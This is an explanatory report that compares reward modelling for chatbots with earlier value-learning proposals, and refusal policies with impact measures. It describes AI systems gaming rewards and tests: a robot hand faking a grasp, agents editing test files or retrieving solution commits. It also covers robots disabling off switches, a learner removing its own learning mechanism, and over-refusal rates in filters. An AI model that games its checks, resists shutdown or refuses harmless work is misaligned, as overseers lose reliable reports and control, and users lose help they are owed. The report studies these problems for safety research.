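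Taylor and colleagues credit Dewey and Bill Hibbard with a general framework that needs three inputs from the programmers:

1. A type of world-state, meaning a way to represent what is going on in the world.
2. A prior over utility functions, which gives each candidate a probability before any evidence comes in.
3. A model that links utility functions to observations, so that the agent can work out what a given piece of evidence implies about values.

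Given evidence $e$, the agent updates its prior to a posterior $P(U \mid e)$. For a single decision with nothing left to learn, it then picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_U P(U \mid e)\;\mathbb{E}\left[U(s) \mid a, e\right]$$

where $s$ is the world-state that follows action $a$. If more evidence could arrive, the agent's plan also has to count the value of waiting or asking for it. Taylor and colleagues thought that this ideal agent was straightforward to write down once the inputs existed, and that specifying the inputs would take significant research.

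Their example of a goal about the state of the world is a system that should put food in a room. Its designers give it a camera, a scale, and a person who presses a button when there is food. The readings are the same whether the room contains a sandwich or contains a printed photograph of a sandwich, a rock of the right weight, and a person whom the system has tricked into pressing the button. Both states therefore satisfy a goal about the readings equally well, but a value learner is supposed to prefer the one with the real sandwich.

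*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) proposed teaching values roughly as engineers teach a network to recognize cats. Nobody can write a formal test for "cat", but a network can learn one from labelled pictures. Soares's system would learn from labelled outcomes, predict the outcomes of its possible actions, and take the action with the best-rated result. The report was one of six that set out MIRI's research agenda (MIRI, *New report*, 2015).

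Soares thought value learning could fail in several ways. The training data might contain happy people and suffering people but no mechanical dolls that imitate happiness, in which case the system might fill the world with dolls. It might also foresee that more training data would lower its rating of dolls, and remove its learning mechanism to prevent this. Its model of the world might also change. A system that learned to value diamond as a pattern of carbon atoms could adopt a physics of protons and neutrons, and then find no carbon atoms in its new model.

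He also considered letting a user control the system through a reward signal, but rejected the idea. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent system of this kind would behave as intended only until it gained decisive control over the signal.

The best-known formal version came from Berkeley the next year. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game between a human and a robot. A parameter $\theta$ specifies what the human wants. Only the human observes $\theta$, but both players receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, both players' actions and $\theta$. The robot therefore has one fixed objective, to maximise this shared reward, and gets better at it as it learns about $\theta$. For example, it should learn that the human wants coffee in the morning without starting to want coffee itself.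 The robot's probability distribution over $\theta$ summarises everything in the game's history that matters to its best strategy.

In the office-supplies example, the human can make two items, and the robot can make either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the robot infers that she favors paperclips, it makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. She would do better to make one of each, worth 1.00, provided the robot reads that as near indifference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. So the human has a reason to teach, even though neither player is rewarded for teaching itself.

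### Ambitious and narrow versions

How well a chatbot's reward model fits the early idea of value learning depends on which version of the idea we mean. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a spectrum of versions. At the ambitious end, an AI learns a person's preferences about the very long term, and could keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. At the narrow end, it learns that the person wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or wants to fix a bug without causing new ones.

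The forum post *What is ambitious value learning?* defines ambitious value learning more strictly, as learning an explicit utility function from human behavior and maximizing it, with the aim of doing better for people than they could do for themselves. The post treats this as a way to define good behavior in theory, and allows unlimited computing power and data. No reward model for chatbot replies comes close to meeting this definition, so the claim of adoption can only apply to narrow value learning.

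Christiano thought narrow value learning could achieve more than it seems to. People have clear short-term goals, such as staying in effective control of their AI systems, and a system that learned those goals robustly could pursue them with great ingenuity while leaving the large questions to its users. Such a system can also keep gathering data and consulting its users as circumstances change. The term shouldn't cover much more than this, because a network that merely copies people also produces behavior they want in some limited domain. If that counts as value learning, developers were already using it when the idea was first proposed.

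### One comparison, step by step

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described the cycle of comparing, scoring and training that language-model developers later adopted. In the paper's experiments, the three steps ran at the same time, and new comparisons improved the scores as the policy changed.

The network's scores become predictions through the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt, the predicted probability that the rater prefers $y_1$ is

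$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

The loss for one comparison is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the predicted probability that the rater would choose the answer they chose. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the difference between two players' Elo ratings used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

In the running example about the president in 2006, the padded answer scores 1.2 and the short answer scores 1.0. The gap of 0.2 corresponds to a predicted 55% chance that the rater chooses the padded answer. The loss is $-\ln 0.55$, or 0.60, if the rater chooses the padded answer, and $-\ln 0.45$, or 0.80, if the rater chooses the short one.

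Training then raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, each by an amount proportional to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. If the rater chose the padded answer and the step size is 0.1, the padded answer's score rises by $0.1 \times 0.45$ to 1.245, the short answer's score falls to 0.955, and the predicted probability rises to 57%. When a rater chooses the short answer, the scores move in the opposite direction. Over many comparisons, these changes balance when the prediction matches the raters' choices, so if 55% of choices favor padding, the gap settles at $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2.

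Only the difference between scores has meaning. Adding 100 to every score does not change any prediction, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled their scores to an average of zero.

### What happens to the three inputs

Reward modelling keeps a simple version of the last of the three inputs in the 2016 agenda, a model that links values to evidence. The Bradley–Terry formula is such a model because it specifies how a person with given values would choose. Reward modelling keeps less of the other two inputs.

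The reward model for a chatbot scores text rather than the state of the world. A reply that claims "I ran the tests and they all pass" gets the same score whether or not the tests ran, unless something in the transcript shows that the claim is false. Training for the 2017 robots had the same weakness, because people judged them from video clips one to two seconds long. OpenAI's announcement of that work described a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it. This is the same failure as the photograph of the sandwich, and it occurred in training within a year of the agenda.

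Scoring text avoids Soares's diamond problem in some cases, an advantage that the early writers didn't expect. The problem arises because the labels refer to parts of a world-model that may later change. Raters and reward models both work with ordinary language, where the word "diamond" stays the same whatever the underlying physics. This doesn't solve the problem, and it helps only with things that people can describe and check from the text.

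In reward modelling, the policy receives a single number instead of a distribution over utility functions. Christiano and colleagues had a rough measure of uncertainty, because they trained several reward networks on different samples of the comparisons. They showed people the pairs of clips on which the networks' predictions differed most, a crude method that made performance worse in some tasks. But they rewarded the policy with the average of the networks' outputs, so it received no information about how much those outputs differed. InstructGPT later used a single reward model.

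Averaging does no harm when an agent can learn nothing more about the reward, because it would behave the same way with the full distribution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point this out in both of their 2016 papers. In the final phase of their game, the robot works alone, and its best strategy is to maximize the average reward. A model that has to write one reply and can't ask a question is in much the same position. The average is no longer enough once an agent can ask, wait or stop.

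### The off-switch example

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the simplest case of this kind. A robot can bypass its human overseer and act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human can let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose the robot's planned action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Only the human can tell which case applies.

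| Robot's choice | Action is good (0.8) | Action is bad (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Deferring is worth 8 because the human stops only the bad action. The robot's incentive to leave its off switch alone is therefore 8 − 4, or 4. In general it is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi^H(U)\,U\right] - \max\left(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\right)$$

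where $U$ is the value of the action and $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that the human allows it.

A robot given only the average treats the action as worth exactly 4 and predicts that an informed human will always allow it. Deferring is then also worth 4, so the robot gains nothing from it. Any chance of human error makes deferring worse than acting at once. If people make the wrong choice 10% of the time, for example, this robot values deferring at 3.6. The robot with the full distribution values it at $0.8 \times 10 \times 0.9 - 0.2 \times 20 \times 0.1$, or 6.8, and still defers. It would stop only if people erred more than a third of the time.

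Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove two general results about when a robot should defer to a human who can switch it off. If the human is perfectly rational, deferring never leaves the robot worse off. If the robot is certain of the human's preferences, it has a reason to defer only when the human is perfectly rational. Almost a decade later, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for a robot that uses a machine-learning model to estimate utilities from what a human communicates. When the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

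The robot's uncertainty protects the human only if it is about right. Suppose the robot overconfidently puts the chance of the bad case at 1%. It then values acting at 9.7 and deferring to a perfect human at 9.9, so it will bypass her if she errs more than about 2% of the time. Making the robot as unsure as possible would make it useless, so designers can't fix the problem that way. Deference can also be wrong, as when a car is driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If there were others, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

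A chatbot can learn to ask before acting without reasoning about its own uncertainty. If raters consistently prefer a model that checks before it deletes files, the reward model will score checking highly and the policy will learn to check. This may work well, but the chatbot learns when to ask from examples, whereas the robot in the game works out from its own uncertainty that asking is worthwhile. The difference will show up in situations unlike the examples, where a reward model may confidently give a risky action a high score.

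### Why comparisons can't identify values by themselves

More comparisons don't necessarily bring a reward model closer to what people value. Suppose that raters choose the padded answer 55% of the time, and add to the Bradley–Terry formula a factor $\lambda$ for how reliably their choices follow their values:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda\,(v(y_1) - v(y_2))}}$$

If $\lambda = 1$, the padded answer is worth 0.2 more to the raters than the short one. If $\lambda = 0.1$, which means the raters are very careless, it is worth 2 more. If $\lambda = -1$, which means they tend to choose the answer they like less, it is worth 0.2 less. All three values fit the data equally well. The standard method sets $\lambda$ to 1.

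Few people choose what they dislike, but systematic mistakes are common. Raters in a hurry might take length as a sign of care. If this adds 1.0 to the longer answer's apparent score, and its real value is 0.8 lower than the short answer's, raters will still pick the longer answer 55% of the time.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They model a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behavior and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behavior, $p(R)$. For any behavior and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behavior from that reward function. So even an observer who could predict everything she does would know nothing about her values without assuming something about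 her planner.

The usual way out of such a puzzle is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, because the simplest pairs are absurd:

- She has no preferences, and the planner just produces her behavior.
- She is perfectly rational, and wants exactly whatever she does at each moment.
- She is perfectly anti-rational, and wants the opposite of everything she does.

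A realistic account, in which she wants to finish her thesis but keeps putting it off, is more complicated than any of these. Reversing every value in that account produces another that is about as complicated.

Christiano and colleagues did include a small model of error. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, to limit how much one careless click could distort the scores. When the scores differ by 5 points, the plain formula gives a 0.7% probability that a person chooses the lower-scoring answer. The adjustment raises this to 5.6%, which reduces the loss for that choice from 5.0 to 2.9. The adjustment does not correct for a shared preference for confident-sounding answers, which, unlike random clicks, doesn't cancel out over many comparisons.

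These objections apply to value learning as well as reward modelling, since Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about value learning from behavior. Both methods need an assumption about human error that the data can't provide. The 2016 framework lists this assumption as an input, with the caveat that nobody knows how to specify it. In reward modelling, the assumption is part of a standard formula, so it is easy to overlook.

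### From the 2017 paper to InstructGPT

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody can write a reward function, such as scrambling an egg. They also give a safety reason, citing Bostrom, Russell and others on the danger of a mismatch between human values and an AI system's objective. They trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots, using human comparisons on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. About an hour of human time was enough to teach one of these robots to do a backflip.

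"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" says in its related-work section that its method could be seen as a specific instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the human may only state preferences. The human therefore can't demonstrate or explain what they want, or signal it by making one paperclip and one staple. The robot also doesn't plan its questions as moves in a game. The same section traces the algorithm to papers on learning from preferences published since 2011, so the method came largely from outside alignment research, even though the motive came largely from within it.

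The 2016 agenda's section on informed oversight matches reward modelling more closely than value learning does. Taylor and colleagues describe training a system to take actions that a human would rate highly. The system would learn a "human judgment" reward function from people's evaluations of its behavior. They call this an approval-directed agent, credit the idea to Christiano, and cite a 2009 framework called TAMER as an early version. They worry that people may be unable to judge the system's work, for example when it plagiarizes a novel and disguises the borrowing.

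In 2018 Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper, led a research agenda called *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Leike and his colleagues wanted agents that follow a user's intentions, but left open whose intentions those should be. They aimed for a minimal solution that works in practice rather than a solution to every safety problem, and they assumed that judging a result is often easier than producing it. They also wanted reward models that express uncertainty, so that an agent could behave cautiously on unfamiliar inputs. This is the part of the plan closest to value learning, and the standard pipeline leaves it out.

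Christiano and Leike both co-wrote the 2022 InstructGPT paper. The paper states that its procedure aligns the model with the preferences of a particular group of people, mostly OpenAI's raters and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values. The method's developers have generally made more modest claims about it than the people who now call it value learning.

### Whether language models already have the values

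Surveys often group the two ideas together. The 2018 survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* discusses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and learning from human comparisons together as "reward learning". This grouping is fair for the inference step. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behavior, commonly assuming that people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. With two options, that assumption is the Bradley–Terry formula. The survey's summary also shows a difference between the ideas, because it describes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a robot learning actively from a human who actively teaches.

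Inverse reward design, another proposal from the Berkeley group, treats a designer's reward function as evidence about what the designer meant. Applied to a chatbot, this would mean using a reward model's score as reliable evidence on familiar prompts and weak evidence on unfamiliar ones, whereas standard training takes the score as given for every prompt.

In a 2023 forum post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that early alignment writers had expected it to be very hard to obtain a function that rates outcomes roughly as people would. He said that GPT-4, when asked whether an outcome is good, answers about as sensibly as most people. He concluded that this part of the problem had turned out to be much easier than expected, though he didn't claim that such a model would pursue good outcomes of its own accord.

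Soares's report gives him some support. Soares imagined a value learner that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second week asking about elevation. By the time it asks whether happy-looking figures need brains, its programmers have lost interest. Any current chatbot can tell which of these questions matters. Language models may also make Armstrong and Mindermann's result matter less in practice. People often agree about who is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann hoped to base assumptions about human error on that agreement. Pretraining text contains many examples of it, because people constantly write about regret, temptation and bad decisions.

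Those on MIRI's side reply that getting an AI to know human values was never the main difficulty. Soares had already written in 2015 that a system smart enough to understand its makers' intentions need not follow them, just as people understand that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraception anyway. He also foresaw that a system with a good model of humans might already have the information it needs, and thought the difficulty was getting the system to use that information correctly.

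I think Barnett is right about the easy cases, which were not obviously easy in 2015, and his critics are right that answering a question well is not the same as having a goal. But neither side can use old papers to settle whether a language model's judgments stay sensible when another system searches hard for outcomes the model rates highly. Soares's dolls were a failure of that kind, and the overoptimization of learned reward models suggests the worry was reasonable.

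Stuart Russell, a co-author of both Berkeley papers, objects instead to a machine ever treating its estimate of human preferences as final, however good the estimate is. The off-switch numbers support him, because even a very accurate estimate of an average leaves out the variation around it. They also show a limit of his approach. The robot's incentive to defer shrinks to nothing as its uncertainty does, so a robot that had learned all it could but was still slightly wrong would have little reason to accept human correction.

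### Constitutions, rubrics and checks

Developers have since used language models' knowledge of values directly. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model compares two answers using a written principle, and its choices replace human comparisons about harmlessness. The reward model then trains on these choices as before. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, which gives reasons for most of its guidance, including guidance on side effects. The company uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible replies.

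A constitution reverses the premise of value learning. Soares thought that people couldn't write their values down precisely enough for a machine, so the machine would have to infer them. A constitution is an attempt to write them down in ordinary prose, for a model that has already learned what the words mean. Inference still happens, but mostly during pretraining, when the model learns what people mean by "honest" or "cruel".

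In its constitution, Anthropic also asks the model not to undermine human oversight, partly because training may have left the model with flawed values. This is close to the reasoning behind the off-switch game, but in the game the robot itself calculates whether to defer. Anthropic's staff instead considered their own uncertainty and wrote a rule, which can hold even when the model is confident. However, the rule works only as well as the training that instilled it, while the robot defers because deferring serves its objective.

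A rubric is a checklist for a particular prompt, and another model grades the answer against it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal and colleagues, uses such scores for subjects like medicine, where no simple test exists. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its Kimi K2 model describes a related method in which the model grades its own answers against rubrics. For the question about 2006, a rubric might give three points for naming George W. Bush and one for using no more than two sentences. The short answer earns all four points and the padded one only three, so the reward no longer favors padding. The reward improved because somebody noticed the problem and wrote a fix, and Soares expected this kind of patching to fail against a very capable optimizer.

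Verifiable rewards go furthest from value learning in one respect and come closer in another.

| Source of reward | What it scores | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Text | Raters' choices |
| Constitution | Text | A written document, as a model interprets it |
| Rubric | Text | A checklist, as a model applies it |
| Verifiable check | The result of running a test or comparing an answer | Whoever designed the check |

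A unit test runs the code, so a model no longer earns reward just by claiming that the code works. In this small way the reward depends on a state of the world, as the 2016 framework required. But nothing in this process infers values, and a model can still get the reward without working code by editing the test file. None of the four sources gives the policy a distribution over what people might want.

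### Assistance games after 2016

Researchers at Berkeley have continued to work on agents that keep a probability distribution over possible goals, now usually under the name "assistance games". For years they could solve only very small games, because planning under uncertainty about the goal takes a lot of computation and the agent also needs a realistic model of how people behave.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) scaled the approach up to a version of the video game Minecraft. A person builds a structure, and the assistant helps without being told what the structure is. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, too many for the assistant to consider one at a time, so a neural network predicts both the person's next actions and the reward, and a search procedure similar to AlphaZero's uses these predictions to plan. The assistant did better than ones trained by standard reinforcement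 learning or by imitation. In a study with human players, it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish their buildings.

The Minecraft result shows that the full mechanism can work outside toy problems, but not that it would work for a chatbot. A Minecraft building has a definite goal that researchers can list in advance and score block by block, whereas nobody has an equivalent list for a request like "help me with my business". No leading developer has publicly described training a released model this way.

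### The verdict on reward modelling

The origins of reward modelling are strong evidence that it adopted narrow value learning, and weaker evidence that it adopted value learning in the broad sense. The same few people link Christiano's essay on narrow value learning, the 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" and InstructGPT, and they themselves compared their method with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. But they took the algorithm mainly from earlier work on learning from preferences.

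Reward modelling shares one part of value learning, a learned score that represents what people want and is fitted to evidence about their choices. It lacks the world-state, the distribution over values and the agent that acts on its remaining uncertainty, so the guarantee of the off-switch game doesn't apply. The learned score alone can predict fairly well which of two similar answers the raters would choose, but only near the training data.

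Reward modelling has served mixed purposes. The researchers cared about misaligned objectives, and companies found that the method also made chatbots far more pleasant to use, which probably explains why it spread so fast. In this report's categories, reward modelling is the adoption of a component of value learning, and it entered a commercial language model in 2022. It arguably matches the approval-directed agents of the 2016 agenda more fully, although informed oversight, the problem for which the agenda listed them, remains open.

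The role of learning from human choices may also be shrinking. Developers give it up in any part of training where they replace a reward model with a test or a known answer. They do so because the check is cheaper and harder for the model to exploit, and they lose no safety property they had been relying on.

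## Refusal policies compared with impact measures

A refusal policy determines which requests a model declines, while an impact measure scores an agent's actions. Researchers wrote several impact measures as formulas and tested them in small simulated worlds, so we can check in some detail whether today's refusals do the same job.

### The world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from ordinary goals that become dangerous when a powerful system pursues them. Shutting down the internet would filter a user's spam, and killing a patient would destroy her cancer cells. The usual remedy is to add exceptions to the goal, such as "and don't kill anyone", but the list has to grow as the system becomes able to do more. Armstrong and Levinstein propose a single penalty for changing the world in any important way:

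$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here $u$ is the utility of the task, $R$ is the size of the impact, and $\mu$ sets how much impact counts.

Their baseline is a world in which nobody succeeds in turning the AI on. They imagine the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. If $X$ is the event that the signal arrives, the AI has a low impact when the world given $X$ is much like the world given $\neg X$.

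No two such worlds would match atom for atom. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world $w$ by a list $V_w$ of millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is the largest gap in probability for any combination of values:

$$R = \max_w \left|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\right|$$

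These variables don't have to matter to anyone. The hope is that no system could take over the world's resources without disturbing some of the variables. Unpredictable accidents incur almost no penalty, even if they have important consequences. For example, an AI might make breakfast for a capricious voter, who then decides a very close election because he had apricots instead of biscuits. The AI has changed the result, but it couldn't have predicted in which direction, so the probability of each result stays about the same.

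Taylor and colleagues describe an impact measure as the distance between the effects of the agent's policy and those of a "null policy". They say its main fault is that the penalty can't separate intended effects from side effects. For example, if the agent builds a house, its operator will live there for years, which will affect the operator's career and the local economy. The agent could lower its penalty by building the house and then keeping the operator out.

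### Penalties for lost options

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues divide an impact penalty into two choices, a baseline state and a measure of how far the current state deviates from it. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus a weighted penalty for the deviation. The agent should then walk around a vase, because breaking it would save only a little time, but still break eggs to make an omelette, because the task reward is large and the agent can't earn it any other way.

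The two obvious baselines for an impact measure lead to odd behavior. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is the state that would have resulted had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of the belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. The stepwise baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. Krakovna and colleagues add a simulation of what happens if the agent stays idle afterwards, so that putting a vase on the belt counts as breaking it.

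Their measure of deviation is relative reachability. Let $\text{reach}(x, y)$ be a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. For a current state $s$ and a baseline $s'$, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(\text{reach}(s', y) - \text{reach}(s, y),\, 0\big)$$

Suppose there are 100 states, the agent can reach all of them, and the penalty doesn't depend on how far away they are. Pushing a box to one side puts 10 of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.1. Pushing it into a corner puts 40 out of reach, for a penalty of 0.4. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives both moves the maximum penalty of 1. It also penalizes breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one.

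Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalize it for changing how well it could pursue them. The reasoning is that a broken machine or an injured worker gets in the way of many goals, probably including the one that the designers should have written down. In a simplified form, which Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use, the agent's score for an action $a$ in state $s$ is

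$$r_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

The first term is the task reward. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could get under auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The weight $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is.

The penalty counts gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses, because an agent about to be turned off could disable the switch. Doing so would make it more able to pursue nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that gain.

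### An agent that tidies a database

Suppose someone tells an agent to tidy a company's database, and an old table of orders is in the way. Deleting the table earns a task reward of 10, and archiving it earns 9 because it takes longer. The penalty uses four auxiliary goals with readable names, although AUP's auxiliary goals would usually be random. The numbers are invented.

| Auxiliary goal | Value after doing nothing | After deleting | After archiving |
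|---|---|---|---|
| Write the yearly sales report | 20 | 4 | 19 |
| Answer questions about old orders | 18 | 4 | 17 |
| Store a new set of records | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Send the newsletter | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| **Average change** | | **8** | **1** |

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, deleting scores $10 - 0.5 \times 8 = 6$ and archiving scores $9 - 0.5 \times 1 = 8.5$. The agent therefore archives the table without needing to be told that the sales report depends on old orders.

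If the weight is below about 0.14, the agent deletes the table, because the extra point of reward exceeds the penalty for the extra change. If the weight is above 9, even archiving scores less than zero, so the agent does nothing.

A refusal policy applied to the request would permit either plan, because tidying a database isn't a harmful thing to ask for and the difference between the plans appears only once the agent starts work.

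### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues first tested AUP in five gridworlds, small rooms where an agent can move in four directions or wait. Each room had one mistake to avoid. These were pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's own off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. An ordinary reinforcement learner avoided only the last two. The full version of AUP avoided all five, and relative reachability avoided three, failing with the off switch and the vase. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to AUP's stepwise baseline and use of absolute change, and expect that relative reachability would also pass every test with those two features.

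A simpler version of AUP, which learned without a model of its world, disabled the off switch. It compared the effects of acting and waiting only one step ahead, before the shutdown would have happened. The version that left the switch alone could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model, which no agent has outside a toy world.

The gridworlds also showed how an impact penalty can paralyze an agent. The 2019 formula divides the penalty by the total value the agent could attain after doing nothing. Reaching the exit ends the episode, so every attainable value drops to zero and the scaled penalty is 1. The exit therefore scores $1 - \lambda$, and agents with a penalty weight $\lambda$ above 1 never went there.

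*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), from the Partnership on AI, introduced a harder test. It is a game built on the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. It earns none for the fragile green patterns nearby, and the safety score measures how much it disturbs them compared with doing nothing. Agents with ordinary training completed their tasks but caused large side effects.

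Turner and colleagues then applied AUP to SafeLife with one auxiliary goal. A small network, trained on images from random exploration, compressed each view of the grid to a single number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number high. They did not design this goal to relate to green patterns.

| SafeLife task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, static world | 28% | Higher |
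| Remove patterns, static world | About 75% | About equal |
| Create patterns, crowded static world | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, with random growth | 39% | 11% higher |

These results are better than one might expect from a meaningless goal, although the agents played on the same levels they had trained on. Agents with a much cruder penalty, for any difference from the starting grid, caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in the second and third tasks, but they usually failed to earn any reward in the last task, where the grid changes by itself. When Turner and colleagues raised the weight on AUP's penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving.

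Neither measure is easy to apply to an agent that uses a computer. Relative reachability in its exact form compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues consider feasible only in gridworlds. AUP needs only a value estimate for each auxiliary goal, but the agent must first learn those estimates. In SafeLife this took a million steps for one goal.

### How refusals work now

Microsoft AI describes refusal training in unusual detail in its report on MAI-Thinking-1. The company sorts prompts according to its written safety policies. A prompt is harmful if the policies forbid some or all of the requested help. The model should then refuse completely, or decline the unsafe part and offer a safe alternative. A borderline prompt involves a sensitive subject but has an acceptable answer, so its training target is "do-not-refuse". For example, a question about how nerve agents affect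 the body might be borderline, while a request for a synthesis route would be harmful.

Hired writers, the company's own testers and automated attack programs supply the harmful prompts. The borderline prompts come from a curated collection and from ordinary training data flagged by the same sorting process. During reinforcement learning, other models check whether each answer complies with the policies, matches the target level of helpfulness and has the right tone. The helpfulness check penalizes unnecessary refusals as well as dangerous help.

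Microsoft AI uses a gate instead of simply adding these scores to the reward model's score. An answer that breaks the policies receives the minimum reward, whatever its quality. The reason is that a weighted sum could favor a harmful answer over a refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers on a scale from 1 to 5, that a well-written harmful answer gets 5 for quality and 2 for safety, and a refusal gets 2 and 5. If quality counts for 70% of the total and safety for 30%, the harmful answer wins by 4.1 to 2.9. This is a realistic worry, because an internal audit found that the reward model gave 87.8% of policy-breaking answers a score of 3 or more.

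A developer can also train a model to reason about the written rules before it answers. The model might then detect that a request for a scene in a novel is really a request for a working recipe. This should help with cases that the example refusals don't cover, but the model is still checking whether a request or an answer falls under a rule.

Classifiers add a second layer of filtering that can stop an answer the main model was tricked into giving. But because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 100 in a million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest will stop 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so roughly 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

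Any evaluation of refusals therefore needs to measure both the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils and the share of acceptable requests that it refuses. A model can get a perfect score on the first measure by refusing everything, or on the second by refusing nothing. Microsoft AI calls balancing the two a key technical challenge in building its model.

### Four cases

The difference between the two approaches is clearest in cases where only one of them would prevent harm.

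| Case | Refusal policy | Impact measure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | Declines | AUP registers little or nothing |
| Harmless request, destructive shortcut | Permits the shortcut | Favors the milder plan |
| Large effect that the user wants | Permits it, if the policies do | Penalizes it like any other |
| Harm spread over many steps | May see only routine steps | Adds up the changes |

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for instructions to make a nerve agent. The chatbot's only action is to write a reply, after which it can pursue its auxiliary goals about as well as before, so attainable utility preservation (AUP) would barely penalize it. To register the harm, the chatbot would have to predict what the user will do with the reply and simulate the consequences far enough ahead. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure covers such consequences in principle, because it compares whole worlds, but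 it would also penalize the design of a successful vaccine, which might change the world even more. Under a refusal policy, the chatbot can help design the vaccine but declines to explain how to make the nerve agent.

**A destructive shortcut.** The database is one example, and coding agents provide real ones. Microsoft AI found that its agents sometimes searched a project's version history for the commit that contained the solution, so it removed all later commits from the training environments. To stop agents from tampering with tests, it resets the test files before grading, hides some changes to the tests, and uses language models to watch for other tricks. The company admits that some ways of cheating remain. Refusal training would hardly help here, because the user has asked for a bug fix and nothing about the request is harmful. Microsoft AI's remedies deal with particular shortcuts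 as people discover them, whereas an impact measure is supposed to work on shortcuts that nobody has thought of. (It might not catch this kind either, since reading an old commit changes very little.)

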